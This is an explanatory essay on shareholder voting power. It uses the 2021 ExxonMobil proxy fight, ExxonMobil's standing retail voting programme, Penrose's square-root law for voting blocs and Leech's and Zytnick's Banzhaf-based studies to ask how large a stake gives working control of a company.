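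Engine No. 1 had an estimated 59 percent of the votes on directors in the 2021 contest at ExxonMobil. A shareholder then normally returned either the company's form or the challenger's, so adding the votes for and withheld from each candidate implies a total for each form. Engine No. 1's form attracted about 1,665 million votes and ExxonMobil's about 1,178 million. Ball and colleagues call the vote extremely close, which is true of Karsner's seat but not of the contest as a whole. His result was tighter because some of Engine No. 1's supporters, including Vanguard, withheld their votes from him.

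Still, either BlackRock or Vanguard could have stopped the revolt alone. If BlackRock had voted its 283 million shares for ExxonMobil's candidates, all four in the table would have received at least 1.38 billion votes, and Hietala, the strongest challenger, would have dropped to 1.23 billion. If Vanguard had done the same, the company's candidates would have won by more. These calculations assume that each firm voted all its shares and that nobody else would have changed their vote.

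BlackRock and Vanguard together held about 15 percent of ExxonMobil, roughly what Rockefeller had held in Standard Oil of Indiana, although the two firms did not vote identically. The Pennsylvania's managers had faced no holders of this size. Engine No. 1 needed to persuade a few dozen professionals at large institutions, rather than hundreds of thousands of people, and to pay for a campaign that none of those institutions had been willing to start.

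Engine No. 1's motive is less obvious. For every $1 billion the new directors added to ExxonMobil's value, its 0.02 percent stake would gain only $200,000, and Skadden describes the fight as one of the most expensive in recent years. Publicity may have been part of the reward. Soon after the vote, Engine No. 1 launched a fund with the ticker symbol VOTE and promoted it by promising to use shareholders' votes actively. A challenger that can profit from a campaign in another way does not need the large stake that the formula above requires.

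By Means's test, ExxonMobil's management kept control, because three of 12 directors are far from a majority and Woods remained in charge. The board also regained its hold over nominations. In 2026 it nominated Hietala and Karsner itself, and each received about 98 percent of the vote, according to ExxonMobil's *Summary of 2026 Proxy Votes* (2026). The revolt is strong evidence that a tiny shareholder can defeat management's candidates if the largest investors agree with it, but much weaker evidence that such a shareholder can take over a company.

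### ExxonMobil's standing voting instructions

Individual investors, who usually support management, owned an estimated 40 to 47 percent of ExxonMobil in 2021, but many of them did not vote. Turnout was 72 percent, which left nearly 1.2 billion shares unvoted, about 16 times Karsner's margin over Oberhelman. A modest number of extra votes from small shareholders loyal to management would have kept one more of the company's nominees on the board.

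In September 2025 regulators approved an ExxonMobil programme that could supply such votes. An individual shareholder who enrols instructs the company to vote their shares as the board recommends at every meeting until they cancel. The instruction can cover everything, or exclude contested director elections and major transactions such as mergers. Enrolment is free, and shareholders can override the instruction for any meeting by voting in the usual way. The company sends a reminder every year, and an extra one before a proxy fight to those who chose to cover everything.

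By March 1, 2026, more than 100,000 shareholders had enrolled. Their instructions covered 119 million shares for all matters and another 31 million with the exclusions, together about 3.6 percent of the company. The 119 million shares alone are about 90 times as many as the directors and executive officers own.

If the company had had those 119 million votes in 2021, on top of the ones it received, Oberhelman would have beaten Karsner, but Hietala and Goff would still have won. The real effect would have been smaller, because some of the enrolled shareholders presumably voted with the board that year anyway. The programme adds to management's support only when it enrols people who would otherwise have abstained or voted against the board, and the available enrolment figures do not show how many such people there are.

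The managers Means described had to collect new proxies every year, and they got no vote from a shareholder who threw the form away. Under the programme's standing instruction, a shareholder who does nothing votes for the board. For the 2026 meeting, ExxonMobil cast all the enrolled votes on April 8, the same day it filed its proxy statement and seven weeks before the meeting. Participants could still change their votes, but that took the effort the programme is meant to spare them.

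Critics object mainly that the program offers only one choice. A pension fund sued the board, accusing it of trying to "weaponize retail shareholder apathy", according to Bloomberg's *Exxon Mobil Shareholder Sues Board Over Automatic Voting Program* (2025). New York City's comptroller, acting for the city's police pension fund, proposed that the company add other standing options, such as voting against the board's recommendations. ExxonMobil replied that the proposal was unworkable and illegal. It could also point out that nobody has to enrol, and that large investors, unlike individuals, already have staff to vote for them.

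The comptroller's proposal won 23.5 percent of the vote in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Exxon Shareholders Strike Down Changes to Retail Voting Program* (2026). ExxonMobil had cast the enrolled shares against it, but they were far too few to explain the size of the defeat. By mid-2026 only one other company, BigBear.ai, had a similar programme (Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, *2026 Proxy Season Trends*, 2026).

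### Board seats that activists win without a vote

Proxy fights like the one at ExxonMobil are rare, but their number is a poor measure of how secure managers are. Activists, investors who press companies to change their strategy or leadership, now usually get directors onto a board by agreement. In the first quarter of 2026, 41 of the 45 seats they won came through settlements, according to Barclays bank figures cited by Crozier and colleagues. The research firm Diligent (2026), which counts a different set of campaigns, found 84 of 85 (99 percent) for the first half of the year, up from 88 percent a year earlier.

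Contests for board seats now rarely reach a vote. Crozier and colleagues found that by June 1, 2026, only one had done so at an American company worth $250 million or more. That was at the supermarket chain Ingles Markets, where the challenger won the only seat it sought. Six other contests had been settled, and the activist got at least one seat in five of them. Some activists don't nominate candidates at all. Norwegian Cruise Line added five directors after the investment firm Elliott Management publicly demanded changes.

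Boards and activists both have reasons to avoid a vote. Crozier and colleagues attribute this mainly to uncertainty about the outcome. Shareholders can now pick candidates from both sides on a single form, and the largest index fund managers have each divided their voting decisions between separate teams, which makes their votes harder to predict. A settlement also lets the board negotiate over who joins it. The other shareholders have no say in that deal, even though the activist's leverage comes from the threat of their votes.

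Many boards settle with activists because they would rather give up a seat than risk a contest, but this doesn't mean that activists usually get what they want. *Shareholder Activism Approaching the 2026 Midpoint* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that only about 17 percent of the year's campaigns had produced board seats, down from about 27 percent a year earlier, although many campaigns aim for something else, such as the sale of a division. The successful ones had won 25 seats at 15 companies, an average of fewer than two per company, which leaves the existing directors with a comfortable majority on most large boards.

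## Why a united minority outweighs scattered voters

Rockefeller had prestige and a strong case against Stewart, and Engine No. 1 had the support of large funds. But a united minority can win without such help, even if everyone votes and nobody follows anyone else. The votes of people who decide separately mostly cancel out, while a bloc's votes all go the same way. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose calculated the size of this effect in a 1946 paper and in *On the objective study of crowd behaviour* (1952).

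### How scattered votes cancel out

Suppose a yes-or-no decision is made by simple majority. A bloc always casts its *R* votes together, and *N* other people have one vote each. Each of these *N* people is equally likely to vote yes or no, regardless of how anyone else votes.

If every yes counts as +1 and every no as −1, the sum of the others' votes is their margin, the number of votes by which one side leads among them. A single vote has an average of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from that average) of 1. The variances of independent votes add up, so the margin among *N* voters has a variance of *N* and a standard deviation, which measures its typical size, of √*N*. For 10,000 people, this is only 100 votes.

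The bloc loses if the others lead against it by more than *R* votes. When *N* is large, the margin follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, so

probability that the bloc wins = Φ(*R*/√*N*)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies less than *x* standard deviations above its average. If the others' margin is smaller than *R* in either direction, the bloc is decisive, because whichever side it joins will win. This happens with probability 2Φ(*R*/√*N*) − 1. The table applies both formulas to Penrose's examples.

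| Votes | Bloc's share of all votes | *R*/√*N* | Bloc wins | Bloc is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 beside 9 | 25% | 1 | 84% | 68% |
| 10 beside 100 | 9% | 1 | 84% | 68% |
| 300 beside 10,000 | 2.9% | 3 | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The smallest example is easy to check by counting. The nine people outside the bloc can vote in 512 ways. In 252 of these they split 5 to 4, and the bloc's three votes decide the outcome. In another 168 they split 6 to 3, and the bloc can either confirm the result or force a tie, so each of these cases counts as half. The bloc is therefore decisive in the equivalent of 336 cases out of 512, or 66 percent, which is close to the formula's answer.

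To be nearly certain of winning, a bloc needs about 3√*N* votes, where *N* is the number of other voters. The share of votes it needs therefore falls as the group grows. With 100 other voters it needs 30 votes (23 percent of the total), but with a million it needs only 3,000 (0.3 percent).

A united bloc outweighs the same number of scattered voters because its votes don't cancel each other out. If 100 people vote separately, they typically produce a lead of only about 10 votes for one side, while a bloc of 100 produces a lead of 100 for the side it wants. Acting together doesn't make each vote more powerful, though. Alongside 10,000 other voters, one person is decisive about 0.8 percent of the time and a bloc of 100 is decisive 68 percent of the time, which is slightly less than 100 times as often.

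### Voting power

A holder's voting weight is the share of all votes that the holder can cast. Voting power is the probability that those votes decide the outcome. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, define it as

power = Pr(yes wins if the holder votes yes) − Pr(yes wins if the holder votes no)

with everyone else's votes held constant. It measures only the direct effect of the holder's own votes, and leaves out anything they might reveal about how other people will vote. By this definition, Rockefeller's block was decisive in 1929, because Stewart would have survived if the same shares had voted for him.

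When the others vote at even odds, a voter's power equals twice the probability of being on the winning side, minus one. The formula removes the effect of luck, since someone with no power still ends up on the winning side half the time. According to Lindner and Machover, in *L S Penrose's limit theorem*, Penrose's 1946 measure was half of this later one. For a bloc of 10 voting alongside 100 others, the 1946 measure gives 34 percent, which is the bloc's 84 percent chance of winning minus the 50 percent expected by luck.

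A voter can win often and still have little power. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives the example of a committee in which 90 percent of the members vote yes. Nearly all the members get what they want, but no single member has any real influence, and neither side has a reason to seek their votes.

### Blocs within blocs

The members of a bloc don't have to agree. They can vote among themselves and then all follow the majority, so a smaller bloc inside the first can control it. Penrose showed that 15 people could decide for 100 million in this way, through four intermediate groups.

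The numbers come from requiring near certainty at every step. Three times the square root of 100 million is 30,000, so a bloc of that size can control the whole electorate. Three times the square root of 30,000 is about 520, and repeating the calculation gives 68, then 25, then 15. The last step is certain because 15 people are a majority of 25. The risks of failure at the other steps add up to about 0.3 percent. A pyramid of holding companies like the Van Sweringens' is much less efficient if its controller keeps a bare majority at each level, since five levels would still require more than 3 million of the 100 million votes.

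But a holding company has a legal right to vote the shares it owns, while Penrose's groups depend on their members' discipline. If the 30,000 stop voting together, the 15 people at the centre have only their own 15 votes. Many of the 30,000 may also have to vote against their own opinion. Gelman points out that blocs magnify small differences, because a split of 10 to 8 inside a bloc becomes 18 to 0 outside it. In Penrose's chain, eight of the innermost 15 can decide the outcome for everyone.

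Gelman also calculated the bloc size that gives each member the best chance of casting a decisive vote. A bigger bloc wins more often, but each member has less say inside it. The best size is about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters, or 140 people out of 10,000. A bloc of that size is decisive about 84 percent of the time.

### Unequal holdings and rival blocks

Shareholders' votes differ in size, so each holder adds the square of their voting weight to the variance of the margin, and the margin's standard deviation is the square root of the sum of those squares. Suppose one holder has 15 percent of a company's votes and 10,000 others share the remaining 85 percent equally. The standard deviation of the others' margin is then 0.85 percent of all votes. The 15 percent block is almost 18 times as large, so its holder practically always wins, as would a holder with only 3 percent.

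The result changes if two other shareholders hold 10 and 8 percent and only the remaining 67 percent is scattered. The table shows the 15 percent holder's lead, excluding the scattered votes.

| 10 percent holder | 8 percent holder | Position of the 15 percent holder |
|---|---|---|
| Supports | Supports | 33 points ahead |
| Supports | Opposes | 17 points ahead |
| Opposes | Supports | 13 points ahead |
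| Opposes | Opposes | 3 points behind |

The margin of the scattered votes has a standard deviation of 0.67 points, so it almost never closes a three-point gap. The 15 percent holder therefore wins when at least one of the other two agrees and loses when both oppose. If each is equally likely to vote either way, the 15 percent holder wins 75 percent of the time and has a voting power of 50 percent.

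The 10 percent and 8 percent holders also have a voting power of 50 percent each, because any two of the three large holders can outvote the third. The largest holder has nearly twice as many votes as the smallest of the three, but no more power. Gelman and his co-authors give a similar example of four voters with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. Any two of the first three form a majority, so those three have equal power, and the voter with 2 votes has none.

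Small changes in the rivals' holdings can greatly change the largest holder's voting power. If the rivals had 8 and 6 percent, the largest holder would still be one percentage point ahead of them combined. It would win about 98 percent of the time, and its voting power would rise from 50 to 96 percent.

In Penrose's simpler approximation for voters of unequal weight, power is proportional to weight. Lindner and Machover show that this can fail even in a large group. For example, if an odd number of voters have equal weights and one more voter has a smaller weight, the last voter has no power. They consider such cases contrived. They proved that in some special cases power becomes proportional to weight as the number of voters grows, and they conjecture that the same is true much more generally. But the approximation requires every voter's weight to be small compared with the total. A company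 with a 15 percent holder does not meet that condition, so its shareholder list can be a poor guide to who has power. Researchers have since calculated voting power in real companies from their shareholdings.

The 75 percent figure also applies only when nothing is known about the two rivals. A shareholder often knows how the other large holders are likely to vote. If both are hostile, the 15 percent holder should expect to lose, and if one is a reliable ally, it should expect to win. Means's condition for minority control, that no rival block exists around which other votes can gather, is therefore slightly too strict. The largest holder can have rivals and still keep control if they are too small or too divided to outvote it.

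A successful bloc also gives outsiders a reason to form their own. Gelman shows this with nine voters who each decide by coin toss. With no blocs, each voter is decisive 27 percent of the time. If three of them form a bloc, its members are decisive 39 percent of the time and the other six 16 percent. If those six then form two blocs of three, all nine voters are decisive 25 percent of the time, less than without blocs. Gelman compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves everyone worse off, and suggests that it could make coalitions unstable. Scattered shareholders have the same motive, but each rarely gains enough to justify organising the rest. A large shareholder's position can therefore last much longer than a faction's in a small committee, whose members can talk to each other.

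### When many owners do not vote

If enough of the others stay away, a bloc can have an outright majority of the votes cast, and it then wins even if everyone else who votes is against it. Suppose the bloc has a fraction *b* of all possible votes and uses all of them, while turnout among the other votes is *t*. The bloc's share of the votes cast is

*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)*t*)

This is more than half when *b* is greater than (1 − *b*)*t*, or in other words when

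*b* > *t* / (1 + *t*)

For an outright majority, the bloc needs 47 percent of all votes when 90 percent of the other votes are cast, 33 percent when 50 percent are cast, and 23 percent when 30 percent are cast. A 15 percent holder has an outright majority only if fewer than 18 percent of the other votes are cast. At Standard Oil of Indiana in 1929, about 90 percent of the other votes were cast, so Rockefeller's 14.5 percent of all votes amounted to only 15.9 percent of the votes cast.

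Attendance rules also limit how much a bloc can gain when others stay away. Under Delaware's default rule, at least half of all votes are cast if everyone present votes, so an outright majority takes at least 25 percent of all votes. If a bloc held 23 percent of the shares and 30 percent of the other shares turned out, only 46 percent of all shares would be at the meeting, and the election could not go ahead. The 23 percent figure applies only if the company has set a lower attendance requirement, or if some owners send in their forms but withhold their votes.

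Low turnout makes less difference when the other voters choose as if by coin toss. If only 3,000 of Penrose's 10,000 people vote, the standard deviation of their margin falls from 100 to about 55. A bloc then needs about 165 members, rather than 300, to be nearly certain of winning. The necessary bloc is only 45 percent smaller, although there are 70 percent fewer other voters.

### When the other voters lean one way

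Penrose's result depends heavily on the even odds. Suppose each of the 10,000 others has a 55 percent chance of voting against the bloc. Their expected margin is then 1,000 votes against it, and the standard deviation is still almost 100. A bloc of 300 has practically no chance, because it would need the margin to be seven standard deviations better than expected. To be nearly certain of winning, the bloc needs about 1,300 votes, enough to cover the expected margin plus about three standard deviations.

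If each of the others votes against the bloc with probability *p*, and *p* is close to one half, the bloc needs roughly

*R* ≈ (2*p* − 1)*N* + 3√*N*

If the other voters lean against the bloc, the square-root term soon becomes unimportant as *N* grows, and the bloc must grow in proportion to *N*. When a million other voters lean 55 to 45 against it, the bloc needs about 103,000 votes, compared with 3,000 if each of them is equally likely to vote either way.

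The 30,000 people who could control 100 million in Penrose's chain are especially vulnerable to a lean among the other voters, even one too small for any opinion poll to detect. If the others split against them by just 50.03 percent to 49.97 percent, the expected margin is about 60,000 votes and the bloc loses nearly every time.

The turnout formula can also account for other voters leaning against the bloc. Let *m* be their margin against the bloc, as a fraction of the votes they cast, so that a split of 55 to 45 gives *m* = 0.1. If we ignore the small random spread, the bloc wins when *b* is greater than *tm*/(1 + *tm*). The table shows the share of all votes the bloc needs.

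| How the others vote | All of them vote | Half of them vote | 30 percent of them vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All against the bloc | 50% | 33% | 23% |
| 60 to 40 against | 17% | 9% | 6% |
| 55 to 45 against | 9% | 5% | 3% |

For judging working control, these figures are more useful than Penrose's because they don't assume that the other voters choose at random. They also suggest why stakes of around 15 percent have been effective. A 15 percent holder can overcome a split of almost 59 to 41 against it among the other voters if everyone votes, and about 68 to 32 if only half of the others do. A 3 percent holder almost always wins in the random-voting model, but it loses if everyone votes and the others split 52 to 48 against it.

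When other voters already lean towards what the bloc wants, the bloc wins more often but has less power, because its votes are less likely to change the result. If 10,000 people lean 55 to 45 towards whatever 300 others want, the 300 nearly always win, but they would nearly always have won without voting.

### When votes move together

A bloc can plan for a known lean among the other voters, but it has more trouble when that lean changes from one vote to the next. The lean can change because people who read the same news or share the same interests tend to shift their votes together.

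*On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond* (Kirsch, 2007) presents a model of "collective bias". In this model, people vote according to their beliefs and knowledge, and the randomness comes from which proposals they vote on. Each proposal has a bias *Z* between −1 and 1, and each person votes yes with probability (1 + *Z*)/2, independently of the others once *Z* is fixed. If *Z* is always zero, this is Penrose's model, and the expected margin grows in proportion to √*N*, where *N* is the number of voters. If *Z* varies and its distribution doesn't depend on *N*, the expected margin grows in proportion to *N*.

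This can greatly reduce a bloc's power even when voters have no lasting preference for either side. Suppose *Z* is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, so that expected support for a proposal varies between 45 and 55 percent. A bloc of 300 alongside 10,000 other voters is then decisive only about 30 percent of the time, compared with 99.7 percent in Penrose's model. If *Z* can be anywhere between −1 and 1, the bloc is decisive 3 percent of the time, about the same as its voting weight. In all three cases, each voter taken alone is equally likely to vote yes or no.

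Kirsch also considers voters who tend to side with the majority. If this tendency is weak, the typical margin still grows with √*N*, but above a certain strength the margin grows with *N*. Unlike the minorities in experiments on critical mass, Penrose's bloc never changes anyone's mind.

The best evidence that real votes move together comes from political elections. If each voter tossed an independent coin, an electorate 100 times as large would typically have a percentage margin a tenth as large. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this on state results in American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. They fitted a curve in which the margin is proportional to the number of voters raised to some power. The coin-tossing model requires a power of −0.5, but the best fit was −0.16, which means that 100 times as many voters only roughly halves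 the margin. They found a similarly weak relationship in elections to Congress and to American state legislatures, and in European national elections.

They then ran a simulation to find out why. They took the presidential votes in 435 congressional districts, shifted each year's results to make the national vote even, and randomly assigned the districts to imaginary states. This removed the national, regional and state-wide swings but kept the differences between districts. The best-fitting power in the shuffled data was −0.494, almost exactly what the coin-tossing model predicts. The shared swings had therefore kept large elections from being close. The paper mentions recessions and scandals, which change many people's opinions at once, among the causes of these swings.

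The criticism addressed a different use of Penrose's mathematics, his argument that a country's votes in an international assembly should be proportional to the square root of its population. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi concluded that votes proportional to population are basically fair. But the bloc result depends on the same assumption about how people vote, and it fails in the same way. In an earlier paper, Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx noted that about 500 of roughly 20,000 contested elections to the House of Representatives over a century were decided by fewer than 1,000 votes. An extra bloc of 1,000 voters could have decided about 2.5 percent of them. Under the coin-tossing model, the figure for a district of 200,000 voters would have been about 97 percent.

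Like the votes of party supporters, the 1929 shareholder vote at Standard Oil of Indiana doesn't fit the model. If the company's 58,000 or so shareholders had held equal stakes and tossed coins, the standard deviation of the margin outside Rockefeller's block would have been about 0.4 percent of the votes. The actual margin was 17 percent. Unequal holdings make a large margin more likely, but not enough to explain this one. Even if the shareholders outside the block had been equivalent to only 1,000 equal holders, the result would have been more than five standard deviations from an even split. Stewart's conduct had moved many of these shareholders in the same direction.

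### People with no prior view

Defenders of the standard measures of voting power say the measures aren't meant to predict elections. The economist Dennis Leech, whom Gelman and colleagues quote, argues that every voter has the right to choose either side, so a measure of the power that voting rules give people should count all combinations of votes equally. Gelman and his co-authors answer that a model can treat all voters equally without treating all combinations of votes equally. It can give every voter the same chances and still have them tend to vote alike. They agree that a constitution shouldn't depend on which states happen to be close this year, but they object to ignoring a pattern found in every voting system they examined. Leech's argument has some force for comparing sets of rules, but it doesn't help predict how often a bloc of 300 will win.

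A better reply is that Penrose's coin-tossers were people with no prior view of the question, which would make elections full of party supporters the wrong test. Gelman himself used the coin-tossing model in his 2003 article on blocs, which covers legislatures, and especially issues where temporary deals are possible. He explained that the assumption reflects a lack of information about how members will vote, and he accepted that it does not suit large electorates.

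This reply justifies assuming even odds, but not assuming that people vote independently. Someone who knows nothing about a group's opinions should give each member a 50 percent chance of voting yes, but should also allow for the possibility that most of them will vote the same way. Kirsch's model does both. People without opinions of their own may also be the most likely to follow a headline or a recommendation, and then their votes no longer cancel out.

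Shareholders with no view can simply do whatever takes the least effort. Some throw the proxy form away, which lowers turnout and helps any bloc. Others sign it without marking a choice, which at a company like ExxonMobil counts as a vote for the board's candidates. Suppose the holders of a fifth of the shares outside a challenger's bloc do this, and the rest vote and split evenly. The challenger's bloc then needs about 17 percent of all votes to tie with managers who may own no shares.

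## How large a stake is needed in practice

Working control is hard to measure because a shareholder who holds it securely rarely has to win a vote. Nobody expects to defeat them, so nobody tries. The economist Dennis Leech, who defends the standard measures of voting power, describes this problem in *Shareholder Voting Power and Ownership Control of Companies* (Leech 2002). A controlling shareholder can pass decisions to the managers informally, and managers who have worked with that person for years may not need to be told.

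Actual votes are a poor guide to how large a stake is needed for control. Few people attended British company meetings in the period Leech studied, and many fund managers with large holdings avoided voting as a matter of policy and put pressure on companies in private. Proxy fights do give a real count of votes, but they happen mostly where someone thinks control is in doubt, so a sample of them would make control look less secure than it usually is.

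### Computing power from lists of shareholders

Leech started from the list of shareholders instead of the record of votes. For each company, he used the coin-tossing model to calculate how often the largest holder would decide the outcome. Researchers call the result the Banzhaf measure, after the lawyer John Banzhaf.

The calculation needs much more detail than companies normally publish. Leech used a short-lived 1980s commercial service that searched British share registers for every holding above 0.25 percent. He and a colleague, J. Leahy, traced shares held through nominee companies to their real owners where they could, and merged the holdings of family members. This gave them ownership data from 1985 and 1986 for 444 London-listed companies without a majority owner. These included about a third of the thousand largest British companies and some smaller ones. Leech chose them because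 the data existed, so they are not a random sample.

In the median company, the list showed 27 holdings with a total of 66 percent of the votes. The other holdings were too small to be listed. Leech therefore did each calculation twice, first assuming that each unlisted holding was just under 0.25 percent, then assuming that the unlisted votes were spread over an infinite number of tiny owners. The true figure should lie between the two results, which are usually close for the largest holder. The table gives the first result for eight of the companies.

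| Company | Largest holding | Second largest | Voting power of the largest holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plessey | 1.9% | 1.5% | 25% |
| Suter | 12.8% | 6.5% | 69% |
| Ranks Hovis McDougall | 14.9% | 3.7% | 91% |
| International Signal & Control | 16.3% | 3.2% | 98% |
| Sun Life | 22.2% | 3.5% | 99.96% |
| Liberty | 22.6% | 22.6% | 50% |
| Bulgin | 31.0% | 22.2% | 86% |
| Securicor | 31.6% | 7.3% | 99.7% |

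The largest shareholders in Sun Life and Liberty had almost identical stakes, but Liberty's second-largest shareholder held nearly as much as its largest, which halved the largest shareholder's power. The shareholder with 16 percent of International Signal & Control had more power than the one with 31 percent of Bulgin.

### Does the 20 percent rule hold?

Berle and Means put the threshold for minority control at about 20 percent, and many researchers have since used the same figure. The London Stock Exchange's listing rules used a higher one, defining a controlling shareholder as one with 30 percent of the votes. In *Minority Control*, an earlier analysis of the same 444 companies, Leech (1999) counted those whose largest shareholder had a voting power of at least 90 percent. A shareholder with a voting power of 90 percent would be on the winning side 95 percent of the time.

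| Largest holding | Companies | Largest holder has at least 90% voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 185 | 0 |
| 10–20% | 125 | 11 (9%) |
| 20–30% | 85 | 32 (38%) |
| 30–40% | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| 40–50% | 19 | 19 (100%) |

Few shareholders with less than 20 percent have working control. Of the 310 companies whose largest holder was below that line, only 11 had a holder who passed the test. Holding more than 20 percent is much weaker evidence of control, since 59 of the 134 largest holders above the line failed. Leech concluded in 2002 that a 20 percent holding can give working control in most companies, but this seems too generous for holdings between 20 and 30 percent, where fewer than four in ten passed. The stock exchange's 30 percent figure was more reliable, since 43 of the 49 largest holders above it passed.

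Under a stricter test, where control requires a voting power above 99 percent, only about 43 of the 444 companies had a shareholder who controlled them alone. The main obstacle was a second large shareholder. In 47 of the 85 companies whose largest shareholder held 20 to 30 percent, the second-largest held more than 10 percent.

### Several large holders acting together

Leech also calculated what would happen if the largest shareholders in each company always voted the same way. The next table shows how often such a bloc would have voting power above 99 percent.

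| Members of the bloc | Share of the 444 companies it would control |
|---|---|
| Largest holder alone | 10% |
| Two largest | 30% |
| Three largest | 51% |
| Four largest | 71% |
| Five largest | 90% |
| Six largest | 97% |

The figures rise quickly because each new member adds votes to the bloc and removes the most dangerous potential rival from the other side. The bloc often does not need a majority. Even with the threshold raised to 99.99 percent, the six largest holders would have controlled three-quarters of the companies, and in well over half of those they together owned less than 50 percent of the votes.

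These blocs were hypothetical, and Leech put "controlling" in quotation marks. He gave several reasons why real institutions might not want to form one. Controlling a company can require a larger stake than is sensible for an investor who wants to spread risk. It can also bring unwelcome publicity and inside information that makes it a crime to trade the shares. BlackRock and Vanguard did not vote identically even when both turned against ExxonMobil's board. The calculation is best read as a measure of how few shareholders would have to agree to control a company. In almost all these companies, winning the support of six would have been enough.

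### Two ways of counting power

All these results depend on the Banzhaf measure. The main alternative, the Shapley-Shubik index, gives very different results for the same shareholders. Leech uses the example of a company with one holder of 30 percent and 70 holders of 1 percent each. A majority requires 51 percent, so the large holder decides the outcome whenever between 21 and 50 of the small holders vote in favor.

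The Banzhaf measure assumes that each small holder votes by tossing a coin. The number on one side is then nearly always close to 35, and in 99.94 percent of cases it falls between 21 and 50, the range in which the large holder decides the vote. The Shapley-Shubik index assumes that all the voters join one side in a random order, and it measures each voter's chance of completing the majority. The large holder is equally likely to occupy any of the 71 positions in the order and completes the majority in 30 of them, so its index is only 42 percent.

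In *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, Leech (2002) rejected the Shapley-Shubik index as a measure of shareholders' voting power, partly for reasons given by the sociologist James Coleman. The index grew out of a theory of bargaining in which the winners divide a fixed prize. Shareholders who win a vote don't divide a prize, because any gain in the company's value goes to all shareholders in proportion to their shares. Coleman also saw no reason to give extra weight to very small and very large coalitions, as the index does.

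Leech also tested the two indices on the 444 companies. He argued that a good measure should almost always be close to 100 percent for holdings above 30 percent, often for holdings between 20 and 30, sometimes for those between 15 and 20, and almost never below that. It should also usually be lower when the second-largest holding is larger. For this comparison he rescaled the Banzhaf figures to add up to 100 percent across each company's shareholders. For holders of 40 to 50 percent, the median Shapley-Shubik index was 72 percent, while the rescaled Banzhaf figure was practically 100. For holders of 20 to 30 percent, the Shapley-Shubik index never exceeded 42 percent. It was also nearly the same for Sun Life and Liberty, at 28 and 25 percent.

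Leech took his standards from Berle and Means's 20 percent line and the stock exchange's 30 percent definition. A measure chosen partly by those rules cannot provide independent support for them. The rules did not determine the detailed results, such as how many holders of 20 to 30 percent lack control because of a rival.

In 1977 the mathematician Philip Straffin showed that the Shapley-Shubik index can also be interpreted without bargaining, and Leech's objection to the idea of a prize doesn't apply to that interpretation. Under the widest version of Kirsch's collective bias, the small holders' shared lean can be anything from certain opposition to certain support, and the 30 percent holder's voting power is exactly the index's 42 percent. Real shareholders are probably somewhere between this model and the Banzhaf model. A Banzhaf figure of 99 percent is therefore better evidence that a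 holder has no serious rival than that it would win 99 contests out of 100.

### Large shareholders in the United States

Jonathon Zytnick applied the same approach to American companies, and summarised the results in April 2026 on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

Among largest shareholders who owned between 25 and 30 percent of the shares, about two-thirds had a voting power above 80 percent, and nearly a third had one above 99 percent. Some who owned only about 20 percent were also above 99 percent. The median holder in the 25 to 30 percent range had few serious rivals, since it owned more shares than the next four holders combined. At 30 to 35 percent, the median holder owned more than the next nine combined.

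The size of the largest stake explains only about half of the variation in voting power between companies. When Zytnick also accounted for how concentrated the other large holdings were, he could explain 84 percent. By his reckoning, a shareholder with 22 percent and no large rivals may be far more powerful than one with 35 percent who faces several big holders that vote together. This agrees with Leech's findings from a different country and century, although both Zytnick and Leech assume that the other owners vote independently.

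Zytnick finds that many shareholders with less than a third of the voting power can dominate a vote, yet under Delaware's 2025 statute none of them counts as a controlling shareholder on the basis of stock alone. A fixed threshold still lets companies know in advance how the law will treat them, and Zytnick does not claim that his figures settle whether it is better than the courts' earlier case-by-case approach. He measures only voting power, so his work cannot show how much of Musk's influence at Tesla came from his 22 percent stake.

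The big index fund managers are often the largest shareholder in an American company, but they rarely own more than 20 percent. When the largest shareholder does own more than that, it is usually an individual, a family office, a hedge fund or another company. So the institutions that worry critics of concentrated fund ownership usually don't control the largest blocks of votes, unless several of them vote together.

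### Shares that go unvoted

Calculations of voting power based on ownership lists don't account for turnout. Leech assumed that everyone votes, and he noted that this assumption makes large holders look weaker than they are.

Individual investors are the biggest source of missing votes. They usually vote only about 30 percent of their shares, according to figures from Broadridge, the company that handles most proxy voting for American brokers. *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* (Brav, Cain and Zytnick, 2021) covers nearly every American shareholder meeting from 2015 to 2017. Individuals owned an average of 26 percent of a company's shares, from 38 percent in the smallest fifth of companies to 16 percent in the largest fifth. A block of a given size therefore tends to gain more from individuals not voting in a small company than in a large one.

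Individual shareholders seem to weigh costs and benefits to some extent when deciding whether to vote. Brav and colleagues found higher turnout among those with larger stakes, when companies were doing badly, and when voting was easier. But even people with no real chance of affecting the result sometimes voted, especially in counties with high turnout in political elections. Individuals' votes also matter in close contests. When the researchers recalculated results as if individuals had voted like other groups of shareholders, about as many results changed as when they altered the votes of the three largest index fund managers.

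Even institutions, which are considered reliable voters, don't vote all their shares. *Institutional Ownership Overstates Voting Power* (Brav and Li, 2026) compared the holdings that investment managers report to American regulators with the votes they cast at 2,857 companies between July 2023 and June 2024. The average institution that voted at all cast votes for 77 percent of the shares it reported owning. For BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the average was 73 percent.

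The main reason is that the shares belong to clients, and many clients keep the right to vote. Brav and Li read what investment advisers tell regulators about their voting arrangements. About 26 percent of advisers accept authority to vote for their clients, 25 percent refuse it, 26 percent leave the votes to clients but offer advice, and 19 percent have different rules for different accounts. Shares lent to other investors and trading shortly before a meeting explain little of the gap.

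*Optional Shareholder Voting* (2026) instead explains institutions' abstention as a strategic choice, since most American investment managers, unlike mutual funds, have no legal duty to vote. If so, they should vote more of their shares when the result is close or the company makes up a large part of their portfolio. Brav and Li found little evidence of either, which suggests that the contract with the client usually determines whether a manager votes, long before the subject of the vote is known. But their evidence comes from routine votes on executives' pay, and more clients might vote in a fight over who runs the company.

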